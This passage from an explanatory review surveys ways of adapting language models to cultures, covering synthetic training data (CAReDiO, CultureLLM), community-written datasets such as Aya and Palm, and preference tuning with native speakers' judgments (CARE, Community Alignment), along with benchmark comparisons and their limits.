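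Almost any fine-tuning will change a model's survey answers to some extent, so Liu and colleagues also trained Llama 3.1 8B on conversations about mathematics. This reduced the divergence to 0.5818. The improvement was about a fifth of that from the social conversations, which is good evidence that the social content had an effect. Training on the conversations without the intention labels gave a divergence of 0.5704, and training on the labels alone gave no improvement, so most of the benefit came from combining the two.

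The survey is not a fully independent test of CLCA, because the model that wrote the conversations had information from the WVS cultural map. Some of the improvement could come from the map's national profiles passing into the dialogues. Although all the training conversations were in English, the models also moved closer to the survey when the questions were in the local language, and this time Qwen 2.5 7B improved too. Liu and colleagues didn't compare CLCA with CultureLLM, because CultureLLM trains on the survey they use for testing.

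### Trained models compared with prompted ones

*CAReDiO* (Yao, Yi and colleagues, 2026) compared CultureLLM with several other fine-tuned systems, including its own. The tests were the easier and harder formats of CulturalBench, part of GlobalOpinionQA, the WVS, and Prism, a collection of questions that people from many countries had asked chatbots. A model rated the answers to the Prism questions from 1 to 5, and these ratings were converted to a 100-point scale for the average. The baseline was a role-play prompt, a form of cultural prompting that tells the model it is a chatbot from the country and knows its culture very well. These are the averages for Llama 3.1 8B.

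| System | What it learned from | Average |
|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | – | 52.45 |
| Role-play prompt | – | 59.39 |
| CAReDiO | Model-written questions and answers, selected by score | 63.07 |
| CultureLLM | Reworded WVS questions | 59.05 |
| CultureData | Existing hand-made cultural datasets | 57.20 |
| CulturePark | Discussions of WVS topics between models playing different cultures | 56.32 |
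| CultureSPA | Invented survey questions whose answers change when the prompt names a culture | 55.24 |
| CultureBank | Posts from TikTok and Reddit | 52.69 |
| CultureInstruct | Instructions generated from web text | 45.50 |

CAReDiO was the only trained system that beat the prompt. CultureLLM came close, but it scored lower than the prompt even on the WVS, the source of its training data (62.57 against 63.93). CultureInstruct made the model much worse, lowering its score on the harder version of CulturalBench from 36.84% to 7.75%, barely better than guessing.

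The results may also understate how much CultureLLM and CulturePark differ from prompting. With Llama, their scores for Italy and Poland are identical to the role-play prompt's on every test that covered those countries. This is probably because neither system had a model trained for either country, so Yao and colleagues used the prompt instead.

CAReDiO starts from the idea that a good training example should be typical of a culture and should also distinguish it from others. A model first writes questions about a culture's values and customs. It then writes several answers to each question while playing different people from that culture. To find out which answers are typical, the same model plays a panel of ordinary citizens, cultural experts and foreign researchers. In theory, each panel member's score for an answer y to a question x is

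score = log p(c | x, y) − log p(c | x),

which measures how much the answer raises the probability that the culture is c. If a panel member thinks there is a 20% chance that the culture is China after seeing the question and a 60% chance after seeing the answer as well, the score is log 3, or about 1.1. An answer that could have come from anywhere scores 0. In practice, the prompt asks the panel to rate how representative each point in the answer is from 1 to 5.

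A second score measures how distinctive the answer is. The model answers the same question for other cultures, and a program checks whether the candidate answer is closer in meaning to the one for the target culture than to the rest. The system keeps the best answer, rewrites the question to draw out more of the points that scored well, and repeats the process. It then removes examples that are too similar to each other and uses the rest for fine-tuning.

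The second score could encourage stereotypes, because it favours what sets a culture apart over what it shares with its neighbours. Yao and colleagues' examples of what their data capture include filial piety for China and being "Inclusive & Diverse" for the United States, which are values an outsider might list. But annotators from the countries concerned rated examples from this dataset as more accurate and more important to their culture than those from other datasets.

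About two thirds of CAReDiO's lead over the role-play prompt came from Prism, and on the WVS the two were almost level (63.89 and 63.93). Prism ratings seem to depend heavily on whether an answer is recognisably about the culture, so sensible advice that applies everywhere would score badly. Human raters from the United States, China, Japan and Poland preferred CAReDiO's answers, but they were instructed to give 2 out of 5 to any answer that would suit people from many cultures. The model that rated the answers followed a similar pattern, giving about 2 to every model without adaptation, including GPT-5.

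CAReDiO separated related cultures better than CulturePark did. Yao and colleagues trained models for China, Japan and South Korea and compared each model's accuracy on its own country's survey answers with its accuracy on those of the other two countries. On average, accuracy was higher for the model's own country by 5.3 percentage points with CAReDiO and 2.4 with CulturePark. CulturePark's Chinese model predicted Chinese answers no better than Japanese and Korean ones.

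The benefit of training was smaller for more capable models. CAReDiO's lead over the role-play prompt was 3.7 points on Llama 3.1 8B, 1.4 on Gemma 3 27B and 1.0 on GPT-4.1. The highest average in the study, 74.09, came from GPT-5 with a role-play prompt and no cultural training. People who can use a stronger model may gain more by switching to it than by fine-tuning a weaker one. Fine-tuning still makes sense for people who need a small model that runs on their own computers.

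CAReDiO can work even when a model writes its own training data. On the tests other than the WVS, Qwen 2.5 7B averaged 58.05 with a role-play prompt and 61.83 after training on examples it had written and rated itself. On Prism, 100 examples were enough to reach its best score. This training could have added very little new information about any culture, so it must mostly have changed which parts of its existing knowledge the model used. Yao and colleagues acknowledge that their approach assumes the model already knows enough about the culture. It wouldn't help with the Iraqi banknotes unless the model that wrote the examples already knew what Iraqis call them.

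## Datasets written by members of a culture

Community-sourced data is useful because members of a culture write or judge the training examples, so they can add facts and customs that no existing model knows. An Iraqi, for example, could supply the missing names for the banknotes in a single line. How much contributors add depends on who takes part, what the organisers ask for and how much of the resulting data is about the culture.

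### Aya's volunteers

Aya was the largest project of its kind when Cohere For AI, the research lab of the company Cohere, released it in 2024. Anyone fluent in a language could join, whether or not they knew anything about AI, and *Aya Dataset* (Singh, Vargus and colleagues, 2024) reports that 2,997 people in 119 countries registered. The team first required an account on Discord, a chat service, but also allowed Google accounts after finding that people in some countries couldn't or didn't use Discord. The volunteers were not a cross-section of their countries, since more than two thirds were between 18 and 35 and 68% were men.

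Volunteers could write a prompt and its answer from scratch, edit an existing pair, or give feedback on other people's work. The team encouraged original examples that reflected the writer's culture, literature, history and region, but let writers choose their subjects. The team also loaded the site with about a million machine-translated pairs to show volunteers what such data looks like and give them something to correct. Volunteers earned points on a public leaderboard, two for an original pair and up to three for an edit.

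People working in the same language rated each other's contributions, and halfway through the project the team began to show each person's average rating on the leaderboard. The team also advised contributors to expand short answers into full sentences or paragraphs, and answers became markedly longer. Longer contributions got somewhat better ratings (the correlation between length and approval was 0.27), though length doesn't make an answer more specific to the local culture.

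This kind of review works poorly in a language with few contributors. The median language had 15 contributors. In 12 languages, five people or fewer wrote everything, and in Zulu and Sindhi, one person per language did all the writing and editing. A model trained on the Zulu examples therefore learns one person's account of Zulu life. Some prolific contributors also misunderstood the task. One person made 3,684 contributions in English, Somali and Arabic that contained no question or instruction. Each used a piece of text as the prompt and its continuation as the answer.

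The finished dataset has 204,114 pairs in 65 languages, from 14,597 in Malagasy to 79 in Kurdish. Volunteers wrote 138,844 of them from scratch. Another 43,641 are edited versions of volunteers' own pairs, so they add less new material than the same number of original pairs would. The remaining 21,629 are corrected pairs from older datasets, including translated ones.

The pairs that volunteers wrote and edited make up only about one in 2,500 of the 513 million examples in the Aya Collection, which Cohere For AI released for training. The rest are machine translations or come from templates. A volunteer writes a template's instruction once in their own language, and a program then combines it with thousands of examples from an existing dataset. The wording is therefore local, but the content is whatever that dataset contained. *Aya Model* (2024), which describes the model trained on this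 material, reports 18.9 million training examples made from templates.

### Palm's smaller team

*Palm* (Alwajih, El Mekki and colleagues, 2025) relied on a much smaller and more closely supervised group of 44 native Arabic speakers, all with at least a bachelor's degree. The team spent about three months on its guidelines, which grew to 100 pages, and met weekly to discuss accuracy and sources. Members wrote most items about a particular country, on topics such as local celebrations, customs, proverbs and food. At least two colleagues then reviewed each item. After a year, the team had 17,411 pairs, 4,211 of them in local dialects.

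The Palm team supervised its writers closely but could recruit them from only 15 of the 22 Arab countries it wanted to cover. For the other seven, including Iraq, two people from neighbouring countries wrote the items. Alwajih and colleagues acknowledge that neighbours may miss details that local people would know. Eleven of the 22 countries, including Iraq, have only 1,345 items between them, and none of the dialect items are in Iraqi Arabic. Palm could therefore easily lack the Iraqi banknotes too.

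Local writers also matter when researchers use the data to test models. On a 10-point scale, GPT-4o scored 7.3 on questions about Djibouti, which had no writer on the team, and 7.5 on questions about Syria. GPT-4o may be good at answering questions about Djibouti, or the outsiders who wrote them may have asked about better-known parts of Djiboutian life. The models showed a clearer weakness in dialect. When Alwajih and colleagues asked a dozen models questions in dialect, the models replied in the same dialect only about 2 to 11% of the time, usually switching to the formal Arabic of books and news.

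### Who controls the result

Community-sourced projects differ in how much say they give contributors. Paid contributors usually have the least. They answer questions someone else has set, and the organisation that pays them keeps the data. The volunteers on Aya and Palm had more influence over the work. Wolof wasn't on Aya's original list of 101 languages, but the team included it after speakers sent in enough examples. Palm's members tested the first guidelines on a pilot dataset and helped revise them, and all 44 are authors of the paper.

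Aya's Apache 2.0 licence lets anyone use the data, including companies that build commercial models. This makes the data more likely to reach widely used models. Volunteers had influence over the writing, but they can't stop a company from using it in ways they dislike.

Some communities decide who may use their data. Te Hiku Media, a Māori broadcaster in the far north of New Zealand, has collected recordings of the Māori language and used them to build speech recognition. Its licence is named after *kaitiakitanga*, the Māori concept of guardianship. Te Hiku acts as the guardian of the data rather than its owner. Outsiders need its permission to use the data, and their use should benefit Māori people. The drawback of such a licence is that the data may never be used to train the large general models that most people, including Māori speakers, use.

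Masakhane, a network of researchers working on African languages, falls between Aya and Te Hiku in how much control community members have. Speakers of the languages help choose the problems, build the datasets and write the papers. Masakhane has published many of its datasets openly, so its members have more control over the research than over how others use the data.

For *CultureBank*, Shi, Li and colleagues (2024) built a system that extracts cultural descriptions from people's accounts of their own experiences on social media. It produced about 12,000 descriptions from TikTok and 11,000 from Reddit. The people who wrote the posts were talking to other users and did not collaborate on the dataset. This approach is easier to scale than recruiting volunteers, and it can record disagreement about a custom instead of a single approved answer.

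People often write about a culture online because they are new to it. *The Culture Funnel* (Sahu, Mofakhami and colleagues, 2026), a study of training data, reproduces a CultureBank question from someone planning a trip to the United States who has heard that Americans are "super friendly" and wants tips on approaching them. An American who has never left the country would be unlikely to ask this.

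### How much of Aya is about culture

A dataset can come from a community without being about its culture. Singh and colleagues' examples from Aya include an Igbo question about how people celebrate the new yam festival and a Tamil question about what artificial intelligence is. Both help teach a model the language, but only the first also teaches it much about how the speakers live.

Estimates of how much of Aya is cultural differ widely. Sahu and colleagues used a language model to label its prompts and found that about 68% had cultural content. In *CARE*, a study of training on native speakers' preferences, Guo, Naous and colleagues (2025) searched the Arabic, Chinese and Japanese parts by hand for questions they could use and kept a far smaller share.

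| Part of Aya | Items checked | Items kept as cultural | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arabic | 14,210 | 457 | 3% |
| Chinese | 4,909 | 1,324 | 27% |
| Japanese | 3,264 | 600 | 18% |

Part of the gap comes from differences between the samples. Sahu and colleagues labelled only prompts that volunteers had written from scratch, in all of Aya's languages. Guo and colleagues covered three languages and don't mention excluding the edited items, some of which began as translations of generic questions. The number of Arabic items is also unclear. Alwajih and colleagues count about 5,000, while Guo and colleagues count 14,210. With the smaller total, the 457 items would make up 9%, still far below 68%.

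The definition of culture probably matters more. Guo and colleagues discarded generic questions, such as how many hearts an octopus has, and kept those about a culture's customs, language, opinions or common sense, or about things distinctive to it. Sahu and colleagues used a broad label, "General Culture", which covers foods, holidays, named people and places, and requests for translation. In another dataset, a request to translate a line about a knight and a "Crescent King" into Brazilian Portuguese had this label, though the line has no apparent connection with Brazil beyond the language.

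People also disagree about which prompts count as cultural. When three people assigned Sahu and colleagues' cultural labels to the same prompts, their agreement ranged from 0.24 to 0.57 depending on the language, where 1 is perfect, and was 0.29 for Arabic. Sahu and colleagues work at Cohere, whose research lab ran Aya, and they used a Cohere model to label the prompts. Their figure is best read as the share of prompts that mention something culturally specific, while Guo and colleagues' figures are closer to the share that could teach a model about a culture.

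Even among the items that Guo and colleagues kept, few dealt with social norms or everyday common sense. They found the same shortage in four other sources, including CultureBank. Writers who can choose any subject may favour a famous dish or festival over a rule of behaviour so familiar that they hardly notice it. To fill the gap, Guo and colleagues turned to Chinese, Arab and Japanese students living abroad, who had recently seen how their own habits differed from those around them. The students searched social media for phrases such as "culture shock" and wrote 646 new questions inspired by the discussions they found.

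### What training on this data adds

Few controlled experiments show what a model gains from answers from members of a culture. The main experiments on Palm, for example, test existing models rather than train new ones. One of the clearest results comes from *Affinage efficace des paramètres pour l'adaptation des grands modèles de langues* (Le Bellier, 2026), a French study that used BLEnD, the benchmark of everyday questions answered by local people.

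Le Bellier trained a separate soft prompt for each of six countries and left the model, OLMo 7B, unchanged. The training and test sets covered different questions. If the test set had a question about preschool snacks, for example, the training set did not include that question for any country. Every question named the country, so even without a soft prompt the model had the cue that basic cultural prompting provides. The table gives the percentage of correct answers, and its last column is the average for soft prompts trained on the other five countries.

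| Country tested | No training | Trained on this country | Trained on another country |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spain | 74.2 | 80.6 | 74.4 |
| Mexico | 72.4 | 80.6 | 73.8 |
| China | 68.1 | 81.4 | 69.0 |
| South Korea | 66.2 | 76.0 | 66.5 |
| Iran | 62.0 | 74.8 | 60.7 |
| Algeria | 55.1 | 72.6 | 58.0 |

Training on a country's own answers added about 11 points on average, compared with less than one point for training on another country's answers. The gain is therefore unlikely to come just from learning to answer multiple-choice questions. Le Bellier also tested this possibility by training on questions with the country's name removed, and accuracy fell to between 42% and 54%. This test is weaker evidence because, without the country's name, nobody could tell which of four countries' answers was correct, so the training mostly taught the model to guess.

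It is less clear what the soft prompts learned. The wrong options in each question are answers from other countries, so a model can do well by picking the food or word that looks most Algerian, without knowing how people use it. A simpler form of this association between words and countries helped a crude program on CulturalBench. Results also had a standard deviation of about 4 to 6 points across runs with different data splits and starting values, and the study covered only one small model, in English.

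In Yao and colleagues' tests, training on existing hand-made cultural datasets did worse than both a role-play prompt and their own synthetic data. Training on CultureBank barely helped, although Shi and colleagues had reported that a model trained on it did better on two cultural tasks. The datasets Yao and colleagues compared differed in size, subject and format as well as in who wrote them, so the results don't show how much local writers contributed.

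Choosing cultural examples from a general dataset doesn't seem to be a good substitute for new writing. When Sahu and colleagues trained a small model on the cultural part of a largely machine-translated dataset, it gained only 0.2 points on NormAd and lost 5 points on a mathematics test.

None of these studies trained the same model on equal amounts of native-written and translated data about the same subjects, which would be the most direct test. Such a comparison matters because native-written data costs much more to produce. In its blog post *The Culture Funnel* (2026), Cohere calls community-sourced data the ideal solution but says that collecting it for every subject, task and place would be expensive and difficult.

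### Choosing data before training

If developers could judge a dataset's value from its text, they could choose the most useful examples before paying for training. In *The Role of Dataset Linguistic Structure in the Cultural Awareness of Large Language Models*, Masoud, Feng and colleagues (2026) looked for textual signs of this value in 9 Arabic, 10 Japanese and 13 Chinese datasets. Most of these were not community projects. Besides the Arabic part of Aya, they included news articles, exam questions and a dictionary-like database.

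For each dataset, they measured how varied the vocabulary was, how often phrases recurred, how similar the examples were in meaning and how clearly they fell into groups. They then used principal component analysis, which combines measures that tend to rise and fall together into a few scores called components. The first component mostly reflected similarity of meaning, and the second mostly reflected variety of wording. The third differed between languages, and in Arabic it mainly reflected richness of vocabulary.

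Next, they trained three small models on each dataset and tested them on cultural knowledge, values and norms. Some components correlated strongly with the test scores. For Llama, the first component had a correlation of 0.85 with scores on one Arabic knowledge test. But the component that mattered changed with the language, the model and the test. There were roughly a hundred correlations for Arabic alone and only nine Arabic datasets, so some would look strong by chance.

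Masoud and colleagues then ran a more direct experiment. They ranked the examples within a dataset with the score

a = Σ x(q) · v(q),

where x(q) is an example's value for feature q and v(q) is the weight of that feature in the chosen component. The sum covers three features, two of which both measure the share of different words in the example. They trained one copy of a model on examples from the top of the ranking, another on examples from the bottom and a third on a random selection of the same size. For most Arabic and Japanese datasets, each selection had about 2,000 examples. They did this with five datasets and three models for each language and component, which gave 15 comparisons with the random selection for each end of the ranking.

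For Arabic, ranking examples by the third component worked best. Examples from the top of that ranking beat the random selection in 9 of the 15 comparisons and lost in 2. Examples from the bottom, which had the poorest vocabulary, did almost as well, with 8 wins and 3 losses, so richer vocabulary probably doesn't explain the gains. For Japanese, examples from the top of the first component's ranking won 8 times and lost once. The Chinese results were weaker and came from smaller selections. Across all 270 comparisons, the ranked selections won 85, lost 62 and tied 123, so they were only slightly better than random selection.

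The same rule could improve results with one dataset and harm them with another. For Mistral 7B, choosing examples from the top of the third component produced its largest Arabic gain with CIDAR, a set of Arabic instructions, and its largest Arabic loss with Aya. Another version of the study, *Beyond Training for Cultural Awareness*, describes the third component as the most robust guide. The fuller results don't support a general rule, and Masoud and colleagues conclude there that the best choice depends on both the language and the model. Their measures don't record who wrote an example or whether it is about the culture, the two things a community project can most easily control.

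## Preference judgments from native speakers and national samples

People can judge an answer faster than they can write one, so a community can supply many more judgments than texts. Preference tuning trains a model on these judgments. One or more models write several answers to the same question, a person picks the best, and training makes the model more likely to give answers like it. People may also recognise a rude or foreign-sounding answer without being able to state the rule it breaks. But they can choose only among the answers they see, and language models tend to write similar answers.

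### How a choice becomes training

A common method is direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023. It needs pairs of answers to the same question, one chosen and one rejected. In an example from Guo and colleagues, Llama 3.1 8B was asked in Chinese whether it is bad to give someone a red envelope with 40 yuan in it. It replied that this wasn't necessarily bad, because money is money. A better answer is that 40 may be inappropriate, because the Chinese word for "four" sounds like the word for "death". If a Chinese speaker chose the second answer and rejected the first, the two answers would form one such pair.

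DPO compares the model during training with a frozen copy from before training, called the reference model. For a question x, a chosen answer y₁ and a rejected answer y₀, the loss is

loss = −log σ(β[log(p(y₁|x) / r(y₁|x)) − log(p(y₀|x) / r(y₀|x))]),

where p is the probability that the model in training gives an answer, r is the reference model's probability for the same answer, and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ). The constant β controls how closely the model stays to the reference. Training changes the weights to make the loss smaller. It does so by making the chosen answer more probable relative to the rejected one, with each measured against where it started.

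At the start the two models are identical, so both ratios are 1, both logarithms are 0, and the loss is −log σ(0) = 0.69. Suppose that after some training the answer about the unlucky number has become four times as probable as before, and the other answer half as probable. With β = 0.1, the value Guo and colleagues used, the expression inside σ is

0.1 × (log 4 − log 0.5) = 0.21,

and the loss falls to 0.59. The wider the gap gets, the less a pair affects the weights, so training concentrates on the pairs that the model still gets wrong.

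The DPO loss reflects which answer people preferred, but not why or by how much. In *The urban right to AI* (2026), a dissertation on the design of public space, people judged pairs of images on several criteria and could stay neutral, yet DPO needed a single preferred image for each pair. The model also learns very little from anything the two answers share. If neither answer about the red envelope mentions the unlucky number, the model can't learn about it from the choice between them.

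### Ratings from nine native speakers

To test preference tuning, Guo and colleagues combined the cultural questions they had selected from Aya and other sources with newly written ones. The resulting dataset, CARE, has 3,490 questions and about 31,700 rated answers in Chinese, Arabic and Japanese. It has 697 to 825 questions about each of the three home cultures. The other 1,245 are about foreign cultures, such as those of Germany and the United States.

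Two native speakers of Chinese, two of Arabic and five of Japanese did most of the rating. For each question, they ranked answers from nine models by cultural appropriateness and rated each answer from 1 to 10. Nine more native speakers each rated the answers to 75 questions, and their ratings agreed closely with the first group's (Krippendorff's alpha of 0.84 to 0.92, where 1 is perfect agreement).

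The high agreement partly reflects the choice of questions. Guo and colleagues left out divisive topics, such as whether security concerns about the niqab are justified, and kept questions on which a community broadly agrees. Even their opinion questions are fairly mild, such as whether Chinese people like stinky tofu. CARE therefore mostly tests knowledge and norms, and provides little evidence about contested values.

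They trained four models on the highest- and lowest-rated answers to each question, using a separate copy of each model for each language. The training sets covered 1,513 questions in Chinese, 644 in Arabic and 757 in Japanese. They held back 150 questions for each home culture for testing. GPT-4o scored the models' answers from 1 to 10 by comparing them with answers from people, and its scores had a correlation of 0.93 with those of native speakers. The table gives the average scores before and after training.

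| Model | Chinese | Arab | Japanese |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 6.49 → 6.89 | 5.33 → 5.84 | 5.09 → 5.28 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 3.78 → 4.88 | 3.30 → 3.86 | 2.63 → 3.11 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 7.28 → 7.61 | 4.61 → 5.06 | 3.78 → 3.97 |
| Mistral 7B | 3.53 → 3.61 | 2.11 → 2.38 | 2.34 → 2.35 |

All twelve averages rose, though some barely changed. Averaged over models and languages, scores rose by about 0.6 points on everyday common sense, 0.4 on social norms, 0.3 on questions about particular people, places and things, and 0.2 on proverbs, slang and other points of language. The larger gains on common sense and social norms are encouraging for deeper adaptation, since substituting names and foods wouldn't help with a question about manners.

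Native speakers can also judge some of these subjects better than others. Guo and colleagues asked locals which test questions they could answer without looking anything up. Depending on the culture, they knew the answers to 87 to 100% of questions on norms and 90 to 100% on common sense, but only 20 to 56% on proverbs and slang.

Annotators rated the answers, but models had written most of them. GPT-4o was one of the nine models, and it scored 8.73 on the Chinese test, far above any of the four models being trained. Part of the improvement may therefore come from small models learning from larger models' answers that native speakers had selected. An Iraqi annotator shown nine wrong names for a banknote could only have rated them all low.

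### Comparison with prompts and general preference data

Prompting sometimes worked better than training on CARE. Guo and colleagues tried a role-play prompt and a chain-of-thought prompt, which tells the model to reason before it answers. In 5 of the 12 combinations of model and language, at least one of these prompts gave the model without CARE training a higher score than the CARE-trained version got with a plain question. For example, Mistral scored 4.37 on Chinese culture with chain-of-thought prompting alone and 3.61 after training.

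A developer can combine training with a special prompt. When trained and untrained models received the same special prompt, the trained model did better in 18 of 24 comparisons. Most of the exceptions involved Mistral, which had gained little from training.

Guo and colleagues also trained the models on two general preference datasets, translated from English, that reward truthful, honest and helpful answers. Models trained on CARE did better in 19 of 20 comparisons. The researchers stress that the general sets contained 3 to 17 times as many pairs as CARE. This is true for Arabic and Japanese, but the Chinese sets were at most a third larger.

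The benefit of the cultural content varied by language. In Chinese, CARE raised the four models' scores by an average of 0.48 points, compared with 0.08 for UltraFeedback, one of the general sets. In Arabic the gains were 0.45 and 0.34, so judgments unrelated to Arab culture could produce roughly three quarters of the improvement.

Preference judgments also worked better than written answers. When Guo and colleagues fine-tuned the models directly on CARE's human-written answers, scores fell below those of the original models in 7 of 12 cases. Qwen's score on Chinese culture dropped from 7.29 to 5.40. Fine-tuning on a few hundred short texts can evidently make a model answer worse, even if each text is correct. DPO uses a reference model to limit how far the weights can drift.

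Gains on other tests were smaller and less consistent. On Chinese questions from BLEnD and INCLUDE, a collection of local exam and general-knowledge questions, accuracy rose by 0.2 to 4.3 percentage points. In Arabic, changes ranged from a 6.1-point loss to a 1.8-point gain.

### Whether stronger models gain more

Guo and colleagues conclude that preference tuning strengthens models that already know a culture well and does little for those that don't. Mistral's results support this. Its scores fell from 3.03 to 2.43 on Chinese people, places and things, and from 2.43 to 2.20 on Chinese proverbs and slang. A few hundred choices between answers are unlikely to teach a model about a subject it knows almost nothing about.

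Llama doesn't fit this account. It started third of the four models on all three cultures, yet gained the most on each. On Chinese people, places and things, it rose from 3.14, about as low as Mistral's starting score, to 3.86. Across all twelve combinations of model and culture, the correlation between starting score and gain is only about 0.1.

Another of Guo and colleagues' experiments suggests why Llama improved so much in Chinese. They trained it on three equal-sized sets of Chinese-language pairs, one about Chinese culture, one about foreign cultures, and one split evenly between the two. The pairs about Chinese culture raised its score on Chinese questions from 3.78 to 4.87, and the pairs about foreign cultures raised it to 4.69, so most of the gain didn't require training on Chinese culture. Llama may simply have learned to answer this kind of question more fully in Chinese.

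In Arabic, by contrast, the cultural content of the pairs mattered. Pairs about foreign cultures lowered Llama's score from 3.30 to 2.98, while pairs about Arab culture raised it to 3.51.

Llama also improved without native speakers' judgments, through a method called MAPO in which the model generated its own answers and a small translation model helped select the preferred ones. Llama's average gain over the three cultures was 0.81 points with MAPO and 0.71 with native speakers' judgments, so much of the knowledge it needed was probably already in its weights. A low starting score can mean that a model lacks knowledge, as seems likely for Mistral, or that it fails to use knowledge it has. Preference tuning helps mainly with the second problem.

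Mixing in foreign material did not cause cultural interference in either language. Llama scored highest on both home cultures after the half-and-half training, with 4.94 for Chinese and 3.54 for Arab. Those scores were only 0.07 and 0.03 points higher than after training on the home culture alone, so it is safer to conclude that the mixture did no harm than that it helped.

### Everyday requests in five countries

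CARE's annotators judged what was appropriate in their culture, whereas Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, asked people which answers they themselves preferred. The team, based mostly at Meta, surveyed 15,000 people through the polling company YouGov, with nationally representative samples of 3,000 each in Brazil, France, India, Italy and the United States.

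The 60 prompts were ordinary requests, such as help with talking to one's mother or a headline for a blog post about a holiday in Miami. Each person saw 20 of them in a local language, with four possible answers. For most prompts, the answers varied along one of the two axes of the WVS cultural map. On the traditional to secular-rational axis, for example, one answer leaned traditional, one leaned secular-rational, and one was balanced. The fourth was Llama 3.3 70B's default answer. Zhang and colleagues scored each choice 1 if it was secular-rational, 0.5 if balanced and 0 if traditional, then averaged each person's scores. They did the same for self-expression and survival values.

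People within each country differed widely. Most had averages near the middle, but many were clearly on one side or the other of both axes. Countries differed much less from one another, although the axes were designed to capture national differences. Zhang and colleagues suggest that this is because their prompts were everyday and non-political, while the WVS asks about subjects such as God, abortion and national pride. For everyday requests, a user's country may do little to predict which answer the user wants, which raises the question of what a nationally adapted model should aim for.

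The models differed from one another far less than the people did. Zhang and colleagues collected answers to the same prompts from 21 models, including versions of GPT, Gemini and Claude, and had GPT-4o compare each answer with the balanced one. In English, nearly all the models' averages were on the secular-rational side of one axis and the self-expression side of the other. French, Italian and Portuguese answers leaned the same way, though less strongly. In Hindi, some models moved towards traditional and survival values.

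Zhang and colleagues report that, in English, the models match only 41% of human preferences. To get this figure, they took the lowest score of any model on each axis and counted the people who scored at least that high on both. The other 59% had average scores below the lowest model score on at least one axis. A person in this group may still be content with the models' default answers to many prompts and prefer a traditional answer to only a few.

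The figure also excludes every case in which someone chose the default Llama answer, which happened 61% of the time in the United States, 53% in Italy, 51% in France, 45% in Brazil and 35% in India. Random choice among the four options would have given 25%. Zhang and colleagues excluded these choices because the default was usually a second secular-rational or self-expression answer, which gave that side an extra option. The reason is sound, but the excluded choices show that the default answer was more popular than the 41% suggests.

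### Why people cannot choose an answer nobody offers

Zhang and colleagues illustrate the problem with a user who writes that they are struggling with a loss. Some people would want an answer that draws on their faith, and others would prefer a secular one. To learn who prefers which, a developer has to show people both. The usual method is to run the model several times and collect the answers. If the model gives a religious answer only 4% of the time, the chance that at least one of four separate answers is religious is

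1 − 0.96⁴ ≈ 0.15.

In the other 85% of cases, a religious person has to choose among four secular answers. They might pick the warmest or the shortest, and a secular person might well pick the same one. Their recorded choices would then be identical, and DPO would train the same model for both. Recruiting more religious annotators wouldn't help, because they would face the same four answers. Worse, the data would show religious people choosing secular comfort.

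Zhang and colleagues found that, averaged over the models, only 15% of sets of four answers contained one that leaned towards traditional values, and 30% contained one that leaned towards survival values. Raising the temperature, a setting that makes a model's choice of words more random, did not reliably help. When a user said they were procrastinating and asked to chat, GPT-4o began all four of its answers with "Of course!" and then asked a version of "What's on your mind?"

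Their remedy is negatively correlated sampling, in which the presence of one kind of answer makes another of the same kind less likely. They ask one model to write four answers at once that "represent diverse values". The model generates each answer with the earlier ones in its context, so it can avoid repeating them. GPT-4o now gave the procrastinating user one answer that suggested five minutes of work and another that praised slowing down for a conversation. The share of sets with a traditional answer rose from 15% to 60%, and the share with a survival answer from 30% to 53%, even though the instruction named neither value.

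### What training can learn from contrasting answers

To see whether this variety helps training, Zhang and colleagues used questions from Prism, which also supplied one of Yao and colleagues' tests. Kirk and colleagues released Prism in 2024. It contains ratings by about 1,500 people from 75 countries who talked to a range of models about subjects that mattered to them. One person who asked what to do about wealth inequality gave 17 out of 100 to the suggestion of banning corporations from owning most of the wealth. Prism records who gave each rating, and *EpiPersona* (2026) describes it as one of the few public datasets with several sets of preferences from the same person. It is less international than the number of countries suggests. *PLURAL* (Agarwal, Shukla and colleagues, 2026) points out that more than 40% of participants came from the United States or the United Kingdom, and only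 about 1% of the comparisons are in a language other than English.

Zhang and colleagues kept Prism's questions and varied where the answers came from. One version used four separate answers from Llama 3.3 70B, another used the original answers from 21 models, and a third used four contrasting answers from Llama 3.3 70B. In each version, GPT-4o picked the answer that best expressed a given value, such as traditional values. They trained models on these choices and had GPT-4o compare the trained models' answers with those of the untrained model. The table gives the percentage of comparisons that Llama 3.1 8B won after DPO, where 50 means no change.

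| Value to learn | Separate answers, one model | Original answers, 21 models | Contrasting answers, one model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secular-rational | 53 | 53 | 70 |
| Traditional | 49 | 56 | 81 |
| Self-expression | 68 | 63 | 96 |
| Survival | 51 | 62 | 81 |

Results mostly stayed close to chance with separate answers, even from 21 models, but rose sharply with contrasting answers from a single model. Zhang and colleagues also tried ordinary fine-tuning, a reinforcement learning method and a larger Llama. They put the typical success rate with contrasting answers at about 70 to 90%, though individual results ranged from 55 to 96%. The weakest results were for secular-rational values, which the models already favoured.

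The contrasting answers helped less with prompting than with training. When Zhang and colleagues gave the models ten examples of preferred answers instead of training them, the success rate was at most 59% for three of the four values. For the fourth, self-expression, it was 77% for one model and 86% for the other.

GPT-4o supplied the training labels and judged the results, with no human participants. Zhang and colleagues argue that this makes the failure of the usual method more convincing, because if a model can't learn GPT-4o's preferences from GPT-4o's own labels, noisier human labels would hardly do better. They concede that the success of contrasting answers is weaker evidence. Traditional and secular-rational values are very broad categories, so a model that has learned to sound more traditional to GPT-4o may not sound right to a religious person in Brazil.

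The contrasting answers also depend on what the model writing them has learned. Llama 3.3 70B can easily write a more religious or more frugal reply to a general question, but asking it for diverse values won't produce a custom it has never learned. Negatively correlated sampling therefore widens the range of attitudes in the answers without adding local knowledge. People could add that knowledge by writing their own answers. Zhang and colleagues allowed this in a preliminary study with about 200 people per country, but only to help choose which values the main survey should cover.

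### The Community Alignment dataset

Zhang and colleagues then used the new sampling method to collect Community Alignment, a public dataset of 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 people in the same five countries. Two thirds of the comparisons are in languages other than English. Annotators chose one of four answers to each question, starting with preset questions and then asking their own. In the first exchange of a conversation, three answers were contrasting and the fourth was Llama's default. The median person made 67 comparisons, compared with 19 in Prism, which makes it easier to study individual tastes.

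At least ten people judged the answers to each of 2,582 prompts, so researchers can measure how much people disagree about the same answers. For 44% of the comparisons, annotators also explained their choice. One person, for example, preferred an answer about children because of its point that each child develops at their own pace. Basic DPO can't use these explanations, but they could help researchers tell whether someone chose an answer for its values or its length.

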